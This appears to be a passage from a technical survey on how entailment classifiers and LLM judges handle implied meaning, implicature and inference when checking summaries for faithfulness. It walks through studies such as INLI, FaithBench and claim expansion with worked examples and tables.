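De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with different material in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They had two LLMs extract statements from 30 short texts and asked people whether each statement was factual, deducible or wrong. They then tested an MNLI-trained classifier on the same statements. Depending on the LLM and the source of the texts, it labelled 85% to 97% of the factual statements as entailed, but only 17% to 72% of the deducible ones. For the deducible statements, it assigned most of the remaining probability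 to "neutral".

### What training on INLI changed

Havaldar and colleagues built INLI to fill this gap. They started from four datasets that already recorded implied meanings. Two contain indirect answers to questions, and two describe social situations and the norms that apply to them. The researchers turned 10,000 records from these datasets into short premises, each with an implied entailment. For the conversations, they put the original question and answer into a template with random names, and Gemini-Pro, a Google LLM, wrote only the implied entailment. For the social situations, Gemini-Pro wrote the premise as well. Gemini-Pro then edited each implied entailment into an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory statement, giving 40,000 pairs.

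In one premise, Maya tells her sister Chloe "with a heavy heart" that she can't donate a kidney. The implied entailment is that Maya realised her choice would probably devastate Chloe. In the contradiction, Maya is confident that Chloe will understand, and the neutral statement is about a decision to move to another state. The four statements are similar in style because they are made by editing a single statement. In an earlier version, the contradictions nearly always contained a negation and the neutral statements were much shorter, so a classifier could have guessed the label without using the premise.

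The six researchers checked 200 pairs, three to a pair, and the majority agreed with the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. They probably agreed more than ordinary readers would, because they were experts applying their own definitions. Some labels are debatable. In one example, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia whether she wants to hang out on a Friday evening, and Alicia replies, "I could do with a stiff drink." INLI labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as implied but "Alicia would benefit from a night out" as neutral, though plenty of readers would accept both.

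Further training on INLI raised the INLI score of a T5-XXL classifier, already trained on all four standard datasets, from 77.8% to 90.9% when explicit and implied entailments counted as one label. Its accuracy on the standard datasets hardly changed. The largest drop was on SNLI, from 93.4% to 92.1%, and accuracy on ANLI rose by 0.9 points.

Part of the improvement may come from the phrasing of the statements. When the researchers trained a classifier on the statements alone, without any premises, it still identified 68% of the implied entailments. The 90.9% figure therefore overstates how well the classifier connects a statement to its premise. Older NLI datasets share this weakness with INLI to a similar degree.

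The gain carried over only partly to unfamiliar material. A classifier trained on the conversations scored 96.5% on other conversations but 69.5% on social situations. One trained on social situations scored 91.3% on other social situations and 79.6% on conversations. When the researchers trained on three of the four source datasets and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 80.4% or 85.1%, depending on which one they left out. Even these tests are fairly easy, because Gemini-Pro wrote the statements for all four parts of INLI and the premises are only a few sentences long. Havaldar and colleagues warn that INLI may not prepare a classifier for formal, medical or legal text. They also didn't test the classifier as a faithfulness metric, so it is unclear how many fair summaries it would keep from being marked unfaithful or how many guesses it would accept.

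LLMs tested in August 2024 got only 61% to 74% of the implied entailments right, even with eight examples in the prompt. Those models are now old, and the test used four labels, so an LLM that labeled an implied entailment as explicit was marked wrong even though it had correctly judged the statement to be entailed.

Separate labels for explicit and implied support may be more useful to evaluators than the higher accuracy. A checker with both labels can accept implied statements in a summary of a chat and reject them in a summary of a contract. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) applies the same distinction to embeddings, using INLI to train a model that gives each sentence one embedding for its explicit meaning and another for its implicit meaning.

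### "Their son Johnny"

In a chat, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and tells her he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, and Greg wants her to pick Johnny up. But she has to work late too, and reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days "in the kindergarten". GPT-4's summary of the chat refers to "their son Johnny".

Nobody in the chat says that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son. "Honey" suggests that they are a couple, and the kindergarten suggests that Johnny is a small child. A couple who take turns collecting a small child are probably his parents, although he could be Betsy's son from an earlier relationship or a nephew who lives with them. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a circumstantial inference, meaning a plausible detail in a summary that the source suggests but does not state. They connect it to Grice's maxim of quantity.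 Greg and Betsy both know whose child Johnny is, so saying so would give more information than the conversation needs.

SummaC is badly suited to this case, even with a classifier that handles implications well, because it compares the summary with each line of the chat separately and the evidence is spread over several lines. The line "Hi, honey", for example, doesn't suggest on its own that anyone has a son.

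The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a small open model, Alpaca-13B. It was the first to measure how common these inferences are. Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that distorted the dialogue or lacked evidence in it, and one of the researchers, also a linguist, sorted the marked passages by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one marked passage. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the LLMs' errors, but only 1% of the errors of BART, an older model trained to summarise. More than half of the older models' errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for the LLMs. As plain mistakes became rarer, debatable inferences made up a larger share of the errors a metric had to judge.

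Ferracane and colleagues argue that circumstantial inferences may be reasonable in everyday chat, where they can make an ambiguous conversation easier to follow. Such inferences are riskier in medicine. A summary might state that a patient has diabetes because the patient and doctor discussed blood sugar, and if that guess is wrong, it could affect treatment. A single threshold for all documents can't reflect that an inference acceptable in chat may be unacceptable in medicine.

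Some circumstantial inferences are weak even in a chat, so the setting isn't all that matters. In another dialogue from the study, Peyton complains that Cameron hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. The researchers consider this plausible, but Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner, as "honey" suggested about Betsy. The inference about Johnny is stronger because several clues support it.

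The instructions to the linguists did not define this boundary. The linguists had to mark new information that relied on "external facts or deductions", unless it was common knowledge or a logical inference. Whether they marked Johnny's parentage would therefore depend on whether they considered it a deduction or a logical inference. The two linguists' markings had an F1 overlap of 67%.

### How the detectors did

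Ferracane and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could distinguish the summaries with marked passages from the rest. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. The prompts for the ChatGPT methods in the table included four worked examples. The numbers are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%.

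| Detector | Summaries by older models | Summaries by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| QAFactEval | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| SummaC, simple version | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC, trained version | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no question | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, search for unsupported passages | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT, separate search for each error type | 75.6% | 70.3% |

SummaC, which had reached 74.4% on its own benchmark, did no better than guessing on dialogues. However, the paper says that scores above the threshold counted as unfaithful, although SummaC gives higher scores to more faithful summaries. This may only be an error in the description. If the verdicts really were reversed, correcting them would raise QAFactEval to about 60% on the LLM summaries but leave both versions of SummaC between 50% and 53%, so SummaC's poor result holds either way.

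More seriously, the test counts every circumstantial inference as an error. A detector that sensibly accepted "their son Johnny" would lose accuracy, even though the researchers argue that such details may be reasonable. The drop from older models to LLMs in the ChatGPT rows therefore reflects both real failures and verdicts that many readers would share.

The best method uses a separate prompt for each type of error to list suspicious passages. Another prompt then rates how well the dialogue supports each passage from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counts as unfaithful. The method was still poor at locating the exact passages, with an F1 of 33% on LLM summaries. But because each type of error has its own prompt, a developer could keep the one for circumstantial inference when checking medical summaries and drop it for chats.

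Another way to make inferences visible is to separate them from the facts they rest on. *FECT* (2025), which checks statements about customer service calls, breaks "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four parts: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The last part keeps the connection that ordinary claim splitting tends to lose. Splitting GPT-4's summary the same way would produce "Someone has to pick up Johnny", which the chat supports directly, and "Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son", which a reviewer could then judge as an inference.

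### Jokes reported as facts

Counting "neutral" as "unfaithful" doesn't protect against false acceptances when a summary takes a joke literally, because the words of the joke are in the source. Ferracane and colleagues call such errors figurative misrepresentation. In their example, Alyssa asks Derek whether he has seen the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem. He says it isn't normal, and she replies that the best part is that Fergie "acts like she nailed it". The summary says that Alyssa likes Fergie's national anthem. She was making fun of it, but a classifier can easily treat "the best part" as praise.

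De Santis and colleagues found several false acceptances of this kind. In one text, Kai really wanted Robin to like an outfit, so Robin "said she loved it". People in the study rejected the statement that Robin loves the outfit, since she was apparently being polite, but the classifier labeled it as entailed. The classifier also accepted the statement that a girl steals, based on a text in which a sales associate had accused her of stealing, and the statement that a man experiences cold weather, based on a text in which he had anticipated it. In each case the classifier matched the wording but failed to detect that the text only reports what someone said, alleged or expected.

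Given "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study", the classifier also wrongly treated "Jesse has to do homework" as a contradiction, apparently because of "even though". These examples come from a small study, but they show that a classifier can be too strict about inferences and too lenient about reported speech.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists rate AI assistants' answers about the news. In one case, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France's own reporting. Gemini cited a satirical radio segment as evidence and quoted its jokes without mentioning that it was satire. One quotation differed from the segment's transcript by only a few words, so a checker given the transcript would probably have found support for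 it. A checker that followed Gemini's link would have rejected the answer, but only because the link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the quoted material.

One possible remedy is to rewrite the source in plain language first. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) and its follow-up, *Reading with Intent* (2025), studied models that answer questions using sarcastic passages. Warning the model about their tone improved its accuracy by a relative 1.8%, and the follow-up found that models understood sarcastic passages better after they were rewritten in a neutral tone. In the blizzard example, changing "The weather's lovely" to "The weather is terrible" would let even a simple classifier reject the misleading summary. But the rewriting model has to recognise the sarcasm, and if it misclassifies a literal statement as sarcastic, it will introduce an error into the source.

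### Summaries by newer models

More recently, Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by a range of models, including GPT-5. The source articles explicitly supported 61% of the sentences and implicitly supported another 13%. About 15% were unfaithful, mostly because the model had made something up. The researchers call a further 9% "out-dependent", meaning that the article supports them only in combination with outside knowledge.

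In their example of an out-dependent sentence, the article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, but the article supports it only for readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Under NLI rules the sentence is neutral, and a strict metric would count it as unfaithful.

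This affects strong models more than weak ones. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were either out-dependent or ambiguous. A metric that flagged all 22% would be misleading, because nearly three-quarters of its flags would fall on sentences that were not clearly wrong. The same metric would be fairly informative about the small model Qwen3-8B. That model had 32% unfaithful sentences and at most 16% in the uncertain categories, so at least two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

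The researchers also tested detectors, leaving out the uncertain sentences. InFusE, which checks summaries with an entailment classifier much as SummaC does, had a balanced accuracy of 46.8%. The best versions of MiniCheck and Lynx, language models trained to detect unfaithful text, reached 60.8% and 66.1%. GPT-5 reached 82.5% with only a prompt, though it may have had a slight advantage because it was one of five models whose disagreements prompted the human annotators to recheck their labels.

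GPT-5 and the other prompted LLMs mostly labeled the out-dependent sentences faithful, the opposite of what an entailment classifier does. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models use their own knowledge without identifying it as coming from outside the article. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of twelve recent models on implied meaning in conversation, reports that the models were similarly lenient, sometimes accepting interpretations that fit the context but needed extra assumptions that human listeners don't usually make.

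LLMs are sometimes stricter than people. When De Santis and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 review inferences it had drawn from descriptions of social situations, it rejected 22.5% of the statements in the study's sample, while people rejected 7%. Some of the difference probably comes from the prompt, which told the model to look for unsupported inferences. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a more lenient prompt, which tells LLMs to accept a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't explicitly support. That standard would probably admit "She declined", but whether it admits "their son Johnny" depends on how the model interprets "strongly".

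## What LLM judges understand and what their instructions allow

An LLM judge might reject "She declined" because it doesn't recognise "I'm too tired" as a refusal, or because it does but is following an instruction to accept only what the source states. A stronger model would misunderstand less often than a weaker one, but it might also follow an overly strict instruction more consistently.

Both errors lower agreement with human raters, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether the model or the prompt needs changing. A developer can often find out by asking the judge whether the woman is coming. If it answers "no" but still rejects the summary, the problem is in the prompt.

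### Interpreting implicature

Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave people and language models the same 36 items. Each item has a short context, a remark and two interpretations, and they chose the interpretation the speaker intended. The speaker means the remark literally in 15 items and implies something more in the other 21.

The items cover three of Grice's four maxims. Sarcastic remarks break the maxim of quality. Numerals and "some" depend on quantity, so "I'm taking five courses" implies exactly five, and "I've done some of it" implies not all. The remaining items depend on manner, where a roundabout wording suggests that the plain one wouldn't quite fit. For example, someone might say that intruders "were the reason behind the passing of the victims" rather than that they killed them.

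| | All items | Literal | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 native English speakers | 92.1% | 93.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 93.3% | 81.0% |
| Gemini-flash-1.5 | 80.6% | 100% | 66.7% |

(The overall figure for people seems to include three attention checks, which all 20 passed. Without those it would be about 91%.)

Both models got every numeral and every "some" item right, and both did worst on manner items about ability. For example, the expected reading of "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board" is that she didn't paint it. Kang acknowledges that the remark could also leave open whether she did, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of misunderstanding. People found manner difficult too, scoring only 79.2% on the items about causes, such as the one about the intruders. People and GPT-4o-mini understood all the sarcastic remarks, while Gemini scored 66.7%.

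That last figure reflects a single mistake by Gemini, because there were only three sarcastic remarks. The overall difference between these two models and people wasn't statistically significant. The prompt may have made the task easier than a judge's normal work because, unlike a typical judge prompt, it explained what an implicature is and asked which interpretation the speaker intended.

Kang also tested two much older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, by checking which interpretation's text each model assigned a higher probability. They scored 44.4% and 55.6%, about as well as guessing. These scores are weak evidence about LLM judges, which answer a question instead of having their word probabilities compared.

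### Prompting with pragmatic theory

Sato and colleagues used a larger test of 520 multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one story, Samantha remarks that her fiancé John is an innocent person, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The right answer is that he thinks she is wrong about John. GPT-4o got this wrong both when asked for just the answer and when asked to think step by step. It answered correctly whenever the prompt told it to reason according to a theory of pragmatics, the study of how people convey meaning in context.

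The most successful prompt summarised Grice's cooperative principle and maxims in a few sentences and asked the model to reason along those lines. It gave no worked examples and didn't identify the type of question. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Type of question | Answer only | Step by step | With a summary of Grice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite deceit | 97% | 93% | 97% |
| Indirect requests | 93% | 90% | 95% |
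| Metaphor | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Irony | 69% | 86% | 92% |
| Other broken maxims | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| All questions | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% |

With the summary of Grice, GPT-4o scored higher overall than the people in an earlier study that used the same questions. Microsoft's phi-4, a much smaller model, improved from 78.1% to 87.7%, about the human level. The weakest models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B went from 62.1% to 65.6%, presumably because the summary can't replace the knowledge of people and situations that the questions require.

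A long, scholarly prompt might help regardless of its content, so the researchers also tested theories unrelated to the task. GPT-4o scored 84.0% when asked to reason according to graph theory. The researchers then invented a "Distance-Primacy" theory, under which anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command. Describing this theory in the prompt gave 86.9%, well below the 94.0% for a description of Grice's theory, so the content of the description seems to matter. But naming the invented theory without describing it gave 90.0%, almost the same as naming Grice's (90.2%). The benefit of a name alone therefore probably comes from directing the model to consider what speakers mean, rather than from its knowledge of Grice.

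Sato and colleagues didn't test the prompt on a judge. This would be easy to try, since a judge deciding whether "She declined" is faithful has a similar task to a model choosing among interpretations. Both are given the implied meaning in words and only have to recognise it. Catching a summary that reports "The weather's lovely" as a sincere remark is harder, because the correct interpretation doesn't appear in the judge's prompt.

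The models that answered in words in these two studies all date from 2024, so current models probably do better. The twelve newer models in *DRInQ* mostly erred by accepting interpretations that needed too many assumptions, which is a different problem from missing an implicature. Some of the remaining errors on such tests may come from the questions themselves. In one question that GPT-4o failed with every prompt, a teacher says of a new student who did badly on her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The expected answer is that he thinks she isn't clever. Sato and colleagues suggest that this question may not have a definitive answer without more context, and that GPT-4o may already be near the highest score the test allows.

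### Two standards for "their son Johnny"

Even a judge that understands a text perfectly needs a support standard, a rule for how much inference from the source it may accept. Two prompts from 2026 set very different standards.

The strict one comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to grade sentences in answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. Every fact in a sentence must be in the passages or "follow directly" from them. The judge must not use outside knowledge and must reject any added detail, "even a plausible one".

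*When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) uses a more lenient rubric to check what an AI agent stores about its user. The rubric accepts anything the source states directly and "a corroborated inference an ordinary reader would draw from converging evidence". Converging evidence means roughly two or more independent signals pointing to the same conclusion. Neither a single weak signal nor mere plausibility is enough.

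For example, GPT-4 described Johnny as Greg and Betsy's son. The strict prompt requires a judge to reject this description because it is the kind of plausible detail the prompt rules out. Under the lenient rubric, the judge can infer the relationship from clues in the chat and accept the description, as an ordinary reader would.

Here are the verdicts each prompt seems to require for this statement and three others. Peyton and Cameron are from the chat about the missing video game.

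| Statement | Evidence | Strict prompt | Lenient rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsy has to work late | She says so | Accept | Accept |
| Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son | "Honey", the kindergarten, shared pick-up days | Reject | Accept |
| Peyton is Cameron's daughter | "Honey" | Reject | Reject |
| Johnny is an only child | None | Reject | Reject |

The lenient rubric therefore separates the well-supported inference about Johnny from the weak one about Peyton, while the strict prompt treats both like invented details. If a summary of Greg and Betsy's chat contained four claims and only the one about Johnny was inferred, the summary would score 75% under the strict prompt and 100% under the lenient rubric, even if the judge understood the chat equally well both times.

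The evidence about Johnny is less independent than it seems, though, because the kindergarten and the pick-up days come from a single remark. A careful judge might reasonably count the two as one signal.

Counting signals works worse for implicature. "She declined" rests on one reply to one question. The reply is sufficient if the judge treats it as a statement of refusal, but if the judge treats it as a signal of a preference, the rubric requires a second signal, and there isn't one. Yet the reply is much better evidence than "honey", because the woman gave it to answer the question. The strict prompt is no clearer, since a judge could decide either that the refusal follows directly from the exchange or that it is an added detail. Neither prompt was written for conversations, so anyone using them for dialogue summaries would need to add a rule for indirect answers.

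The lenient rubric comes from work on memory, where a mistake can do lasting damage because, as Owolabi and colleagues point out, an agent may later treat a weakly supported memory as an established fact. But people seldom list their own interests, so a memory system that stored only explicit statements would record little about its user. The rubric offsets its leniency with a stricter standard for values. If someone's posts mention a weekly run, new running shoes and a half-marathon, a judge may accept "enjoys running" but not "values discipline", because activities alone don't establish a principle.

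### When the wording doesn't settle the verdict

Even this carefully worded rubric left much to the judges' interpretation. Owolabi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 apply it to the same 954 assertions about 20 invented users. The table shows the share each judge accepted.

| Type of assertion | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and beliefs | 194 | 84.0% | 62.4% |
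| Everything else | 760 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Gemini accepted about 42 more of the value assertions than GPT-5 did. Random variation probably doesn't explain the gap, since making Gemini's output more random changed its acceptance rate for values by only half a point. GPT-5 probably required stronger evidence of a principle. The study has no human labels for the assertions, so these figures can't establish which judge was right. They do show that two strong models can apply the same support standard differently, and that the difference was concentrated in the category that required the most interpretation.

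Pham and colleagues, by contrast, give their judge very strict instructions but apply a lenient threshold to its answers. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the passages support a sentence. They count the sentence as unsupported only if the judge assigns "Yes" a probability below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in three billion.

They chose this cutoff by comparing the judge with human labels on half of a set of responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs with human-marked errors. On the other half, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Gemma gave 46% of sentences a probability below 0.001, so an ordinary cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected at least that many. Human annotators had marked errors in only 12.2% of the RAGTruth sentences that models wrote in their own words. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same sentences, but the gap is large enough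 to suggest that the prompt, taken literally, sets a much stricter standard than the annotators applied.

A cutoff like this can bring a judge closer to human raters without a change to the prompt, but it only moves the point on the judge's scale at which a sentence fails. If the judge gives "their son Johnny" and an invented detail the same low probability, no cutoff can accept one and reject the other. The best cutoff may also depend on the material. On questions from ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations, the judge marked 27.9% of a Llama model's own sentences as unsupported, while human annotators marked 33.2% as unsupported in a sample of 250. So the cutoff that corrected an overly strict judge on one dataset may have been slightly too lenient on this one.

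Judges can also fail to follow part of their instructions. Pham and colleagues' prompt for comparing whole answers tells the judge to favour neither quotation nor paraphrase. They tested it on 404 pairs that gave the same content once in the source's exact words and once in a model's own. Gemma chose the copied version 47.2% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, with the same prompt, chose it 62.9% of the time. A developer who relied on the prompt's wording would have missed this preference, which penalises paraphrase even when the meaning is identical.

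### FaithBench and harmless additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tried to record human tolerance for inference in the labels themselves. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked unsupported passages in summaries by ten language models. They divided these passages into three categories:

- An unwanted passage contradicts the source or adds something that the source doesn't support and that isn't common knowledge.
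- A benign passage goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- A questionable passage is one that different people would classify differently, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

One benign example describes the University of Mississippi as having a diverse student body. The source says only that 23% of students belong to minorities and that international students come from 90 countries. The description is an implied entailment in Havaldar and colleagues' sense, and the strict prompt would reject it.

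The distinction between benign and unwanted is hard to apply. One source describes *Finding Dory* as having a director and a screenplay, and the annotators considered it benign for a summary to call it a film. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries by 22 February 2020. The annotators labelled the phrase "cases of the disease" unwanted, on the grounds that the source doesn't mention a disease. Most readers would probably find that inference at least as safe as the one about the film.

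The annotators' level of agreement shows this difficulty. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from fully consistent ones. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable ones, with benign and consistent summaries counted together. Both figures reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

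FaithBench became known for how badly automatic detectors did on it. Twelve detectors, including four versions of GPT, had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best, at 57.7%.

The way the researchers chose the texts partly explains that result. To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious cases, they ran five popular detectors on a large set of summaries and kept the source texts on which the detectors disagreed most. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on it can't exceed 60%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. But selection doesn't fully explain the result, because detectors that had no part in choosing the texts, including GPT-4-Turbo, also did poorly.

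FaithBench counted benign additions as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinations. A judge that followed the strict prompt perfectly would reject the film and the diverse student body, and FaithBench would record both verdicts as errors. The errors behind the balanced accuracies therefore include both real misunderstandings and verdicts that were correct under the prompt's stricter standard.

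### Showing the judge human annotations

A later study from the same group, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), used an expanded FaithBench with 750 summaries. Its main test excluded the debatable ones, of which 84 were benign and 67 questionable. On the remaining 599, GPT-4o reached 62.5%, up from 56.3% in the original study with much the same prompt. The comparison is rough because the summaries and the method of combining annotators' labels also changed, but it suggests that debatable cases explain only part of the poor results.

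The group's main proposal was FaithJudge, which shows the judge how people graded other summaries of the same article. Each article in FaithBench has ten summaries. When the judge grades one, its prompt includes the other nine, with the problem passages marked, labelled and linked to the relevant parts of the source. The table compares each model's balanced accuracy with FaithJudge on the 599 summaries to its best result from three prompts without examples.

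| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Every judge except the smallest Llama improved, by 8.9 to 15.2 points. With RAGTruth's human annotations as examples, the method also raised balanced accuracy on other tasks, from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data and from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering.

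The examples may help by showing the judge what standard the annotators applied or by pointing out specific mistakes, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. If three models misread the same sentence of an article and the judge sees two of those errors marked, it can recognise the third without understanding the sentence any better. That would be fine for a leaderboard, where new models keep summarising the same articles, but it wouldn't help a developer whose users supply new documents every day, because those have no annotated summaries.

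More examples mainly made the judge catch more hallucinations, at the cost of flagging slightly more good summaries. FaithJudge therefore mostly reduces false acceptances, whereas implied meaning also requires a judge to tolerate reasonable additions. Its verdicts on the debatable summaries were much less consistent:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |
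| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |

The researchers also let the judge use "benign" as a separate verdict. It gave that label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, calling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. The judge evidently didn't learn from annotated examples what the annotators counted as benign, which isn't surprising because the annotators often disagreed about it.

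### Writing a standard for each question

A more direct approach is to spell out, for each question, what the judge should accept. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini et al., 2026) does this for models that answer questions about audio clips. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so there are several good ways to respond. If a clip contains only a piano and the question asks which violin technique the player is using, a model could correct the mistake or say that it can't identify a technique.

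Each of the 12,000 questions has its own rubric, which states what makes an answer hallucinated or grounded. A language model, MiniMax M3, drafts each rubric from the question and a written description of the clip. Seven people labelled 1,000 answers, and the researchers looked at cases where the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, disagreed with their labels. If a rubric for the piano clip accepted only answers that correct the question, the judge would reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", although a human would consider it grounded. The researchers use disagreements like this to revise how they generate rubrics, so that the rubrics also accept an honest admission of uncertainty but still reject an invented technique.

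The judge in that example would have understood the answer but rejected it because the rubric's author hadn't thought of it, much as a list of reference answers can omit a correct one. Unlike a list, a rubric can describe a whole class of answers. For the party invitation, it might read: "Faithful if the summary says that she is too tired, or conveys that she isn't coming. Unfaithful if it says that she is ill, or that she will come." This tells the judge what the reply implies and allows it to accept that meaning, so neither a weak grasp of implicature nor a vague support standard should lead to an error.

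Whoever writes the rubric then has to do the interpretation. If a language model drafts it and takes a sarcastic remark literally, every judge that uses the rubric will repeat the mistake. The information given to the judge also limits what it can verify. In *MISHAP-Bench*, the judge reads a description of the clip and doesn't hear the audio. Some music clips come with little more than the type of drum stroke and the pitch, so a model that correctly describes another feature of the sound could be marked as hallucinating. Human checks of the rubrics help with both problems, but developers should measure agreement on answers that weren't used to revise the rubrics. Otherwise, the rubrics may have been fitted to the labels.

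## Statements that are literally true but misleading

An output can mislead even when it adds nothing to its source. Suppose the source says that John decided on Monday to break up with Marilyn and had a fight with her on Wednesday. The output "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" states nothing false, but most readers will wrongly conclude that the fight came first and helped cause the decision.

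A claim checker would extract "John had a fight with Marilyn" and "John decided to break up with Marilyn", find support for each, and give the sentence a perfect score. Splitting a text into claims is known to lose order and causation, but keeping this sentence whole wouldn't necessarily help, because in standard logic "A and B" is true whenever both are, regardless of which happened first.

### Why a sound conclusion can mislead

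The example comes from *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026). In a neurosymbolic fact-checker, a language model translates a claim into a logical formula, and a logic program tests whether the formula follows from premises known to be true. If it does, the claim is logically sound.

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* that most automated fact-checkers return little more than a verdict, so their confident mistakes look just like their correct answers. A logic program can also return a proof, which a second program can check.

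But the proof covers only what the formula states. Chan and colleagues argue that readers routinely infer more from a sentence than its formula contains, and that the premises may not support those inferences. They call a claim misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. Two of their cases start from a single verified premise, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%."

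In one case, the claim to check is "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%."

1. The language model translates the claim as "A or B", where A is the rise for France and B is the rise for other countries.
2. In logic, "A or B" is true if at least one part is true. The premise establishes A, so the program accepts the claim without any evidence for B.
3. People who hear "A or B" normally conclude that each is possible. They will therefore think that tariffs for other European countries might go up.
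4. Nothing in the premise supports that conclusion.

The program would accept "either France or Japan" just as readily.

In the other case, the claim is "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Standard logic counts an "if" sentence as false only when the "if" part is true and the rest is false. The premise says the tariffs will go up, so the claim can't be false, and the program accepts it even though the premise doesn't mention interest rates. But people often read "if" as "only if". A child who hears "If you finish your homework, you can watch television" understands there will be no television otherwise. A reader of the tariff claim will likewise conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase. According to the premise, the tariffs will go up anyway, so an importer who expects a rate cut could plan for the wrong prices.

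These cases prove the logical point but are somewhat artificial. Few people who know that French tariffs are going up would say "either France or some other European countries". Chan and colleagues note that "or" is common in official announcements and news reports, but the speakers in their examples seem not to know which alternative is true. The sentence about John and Marilyn is more realistic, and a more detailed formula could catch it by recording when each event happened. But it is difficult to decide what the formula has to include. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to write a claim in checkable form.

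### Claim expansion

Chan and colleagues propose a repair called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, including ones that don't strictly follow. The logic program then checks each inference against the verified premises, and the claim's score is the share that pass:

score = supported inferences / all inferences

Suppose the source says that John told his sister on Monday that he had decided to leave his girlfriend, Marilyn, and that he and Marilyn had a fight on Wednesday. The model might list these inferences:

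| Inference | Supported? |
|---|---|
| John and Marilyn were a couple | Yes |
| John wanted the relationship to end | Yes |
| The fight came before the decision | No |
| The fight contributed to the decision | No |

The sentence scores 2/4, or 0.5, whereas checking only its stated claims gave it 2/2.

The score depends heavily on what else the model lists. If it adds six safe inferences, such as "John and Marilyn know each other", the misleading sentence's score rises to 8/10. A model may also add implications that no reader would draw. Suppose the fight really did come first and cause the decision, so that the source supports all four inferences. The sentence is then accurate, but if the model adds "Marilyn had been unfaithful", its score falls from 4/4 to 4/5, which equals the misleading sentence's 8/10.

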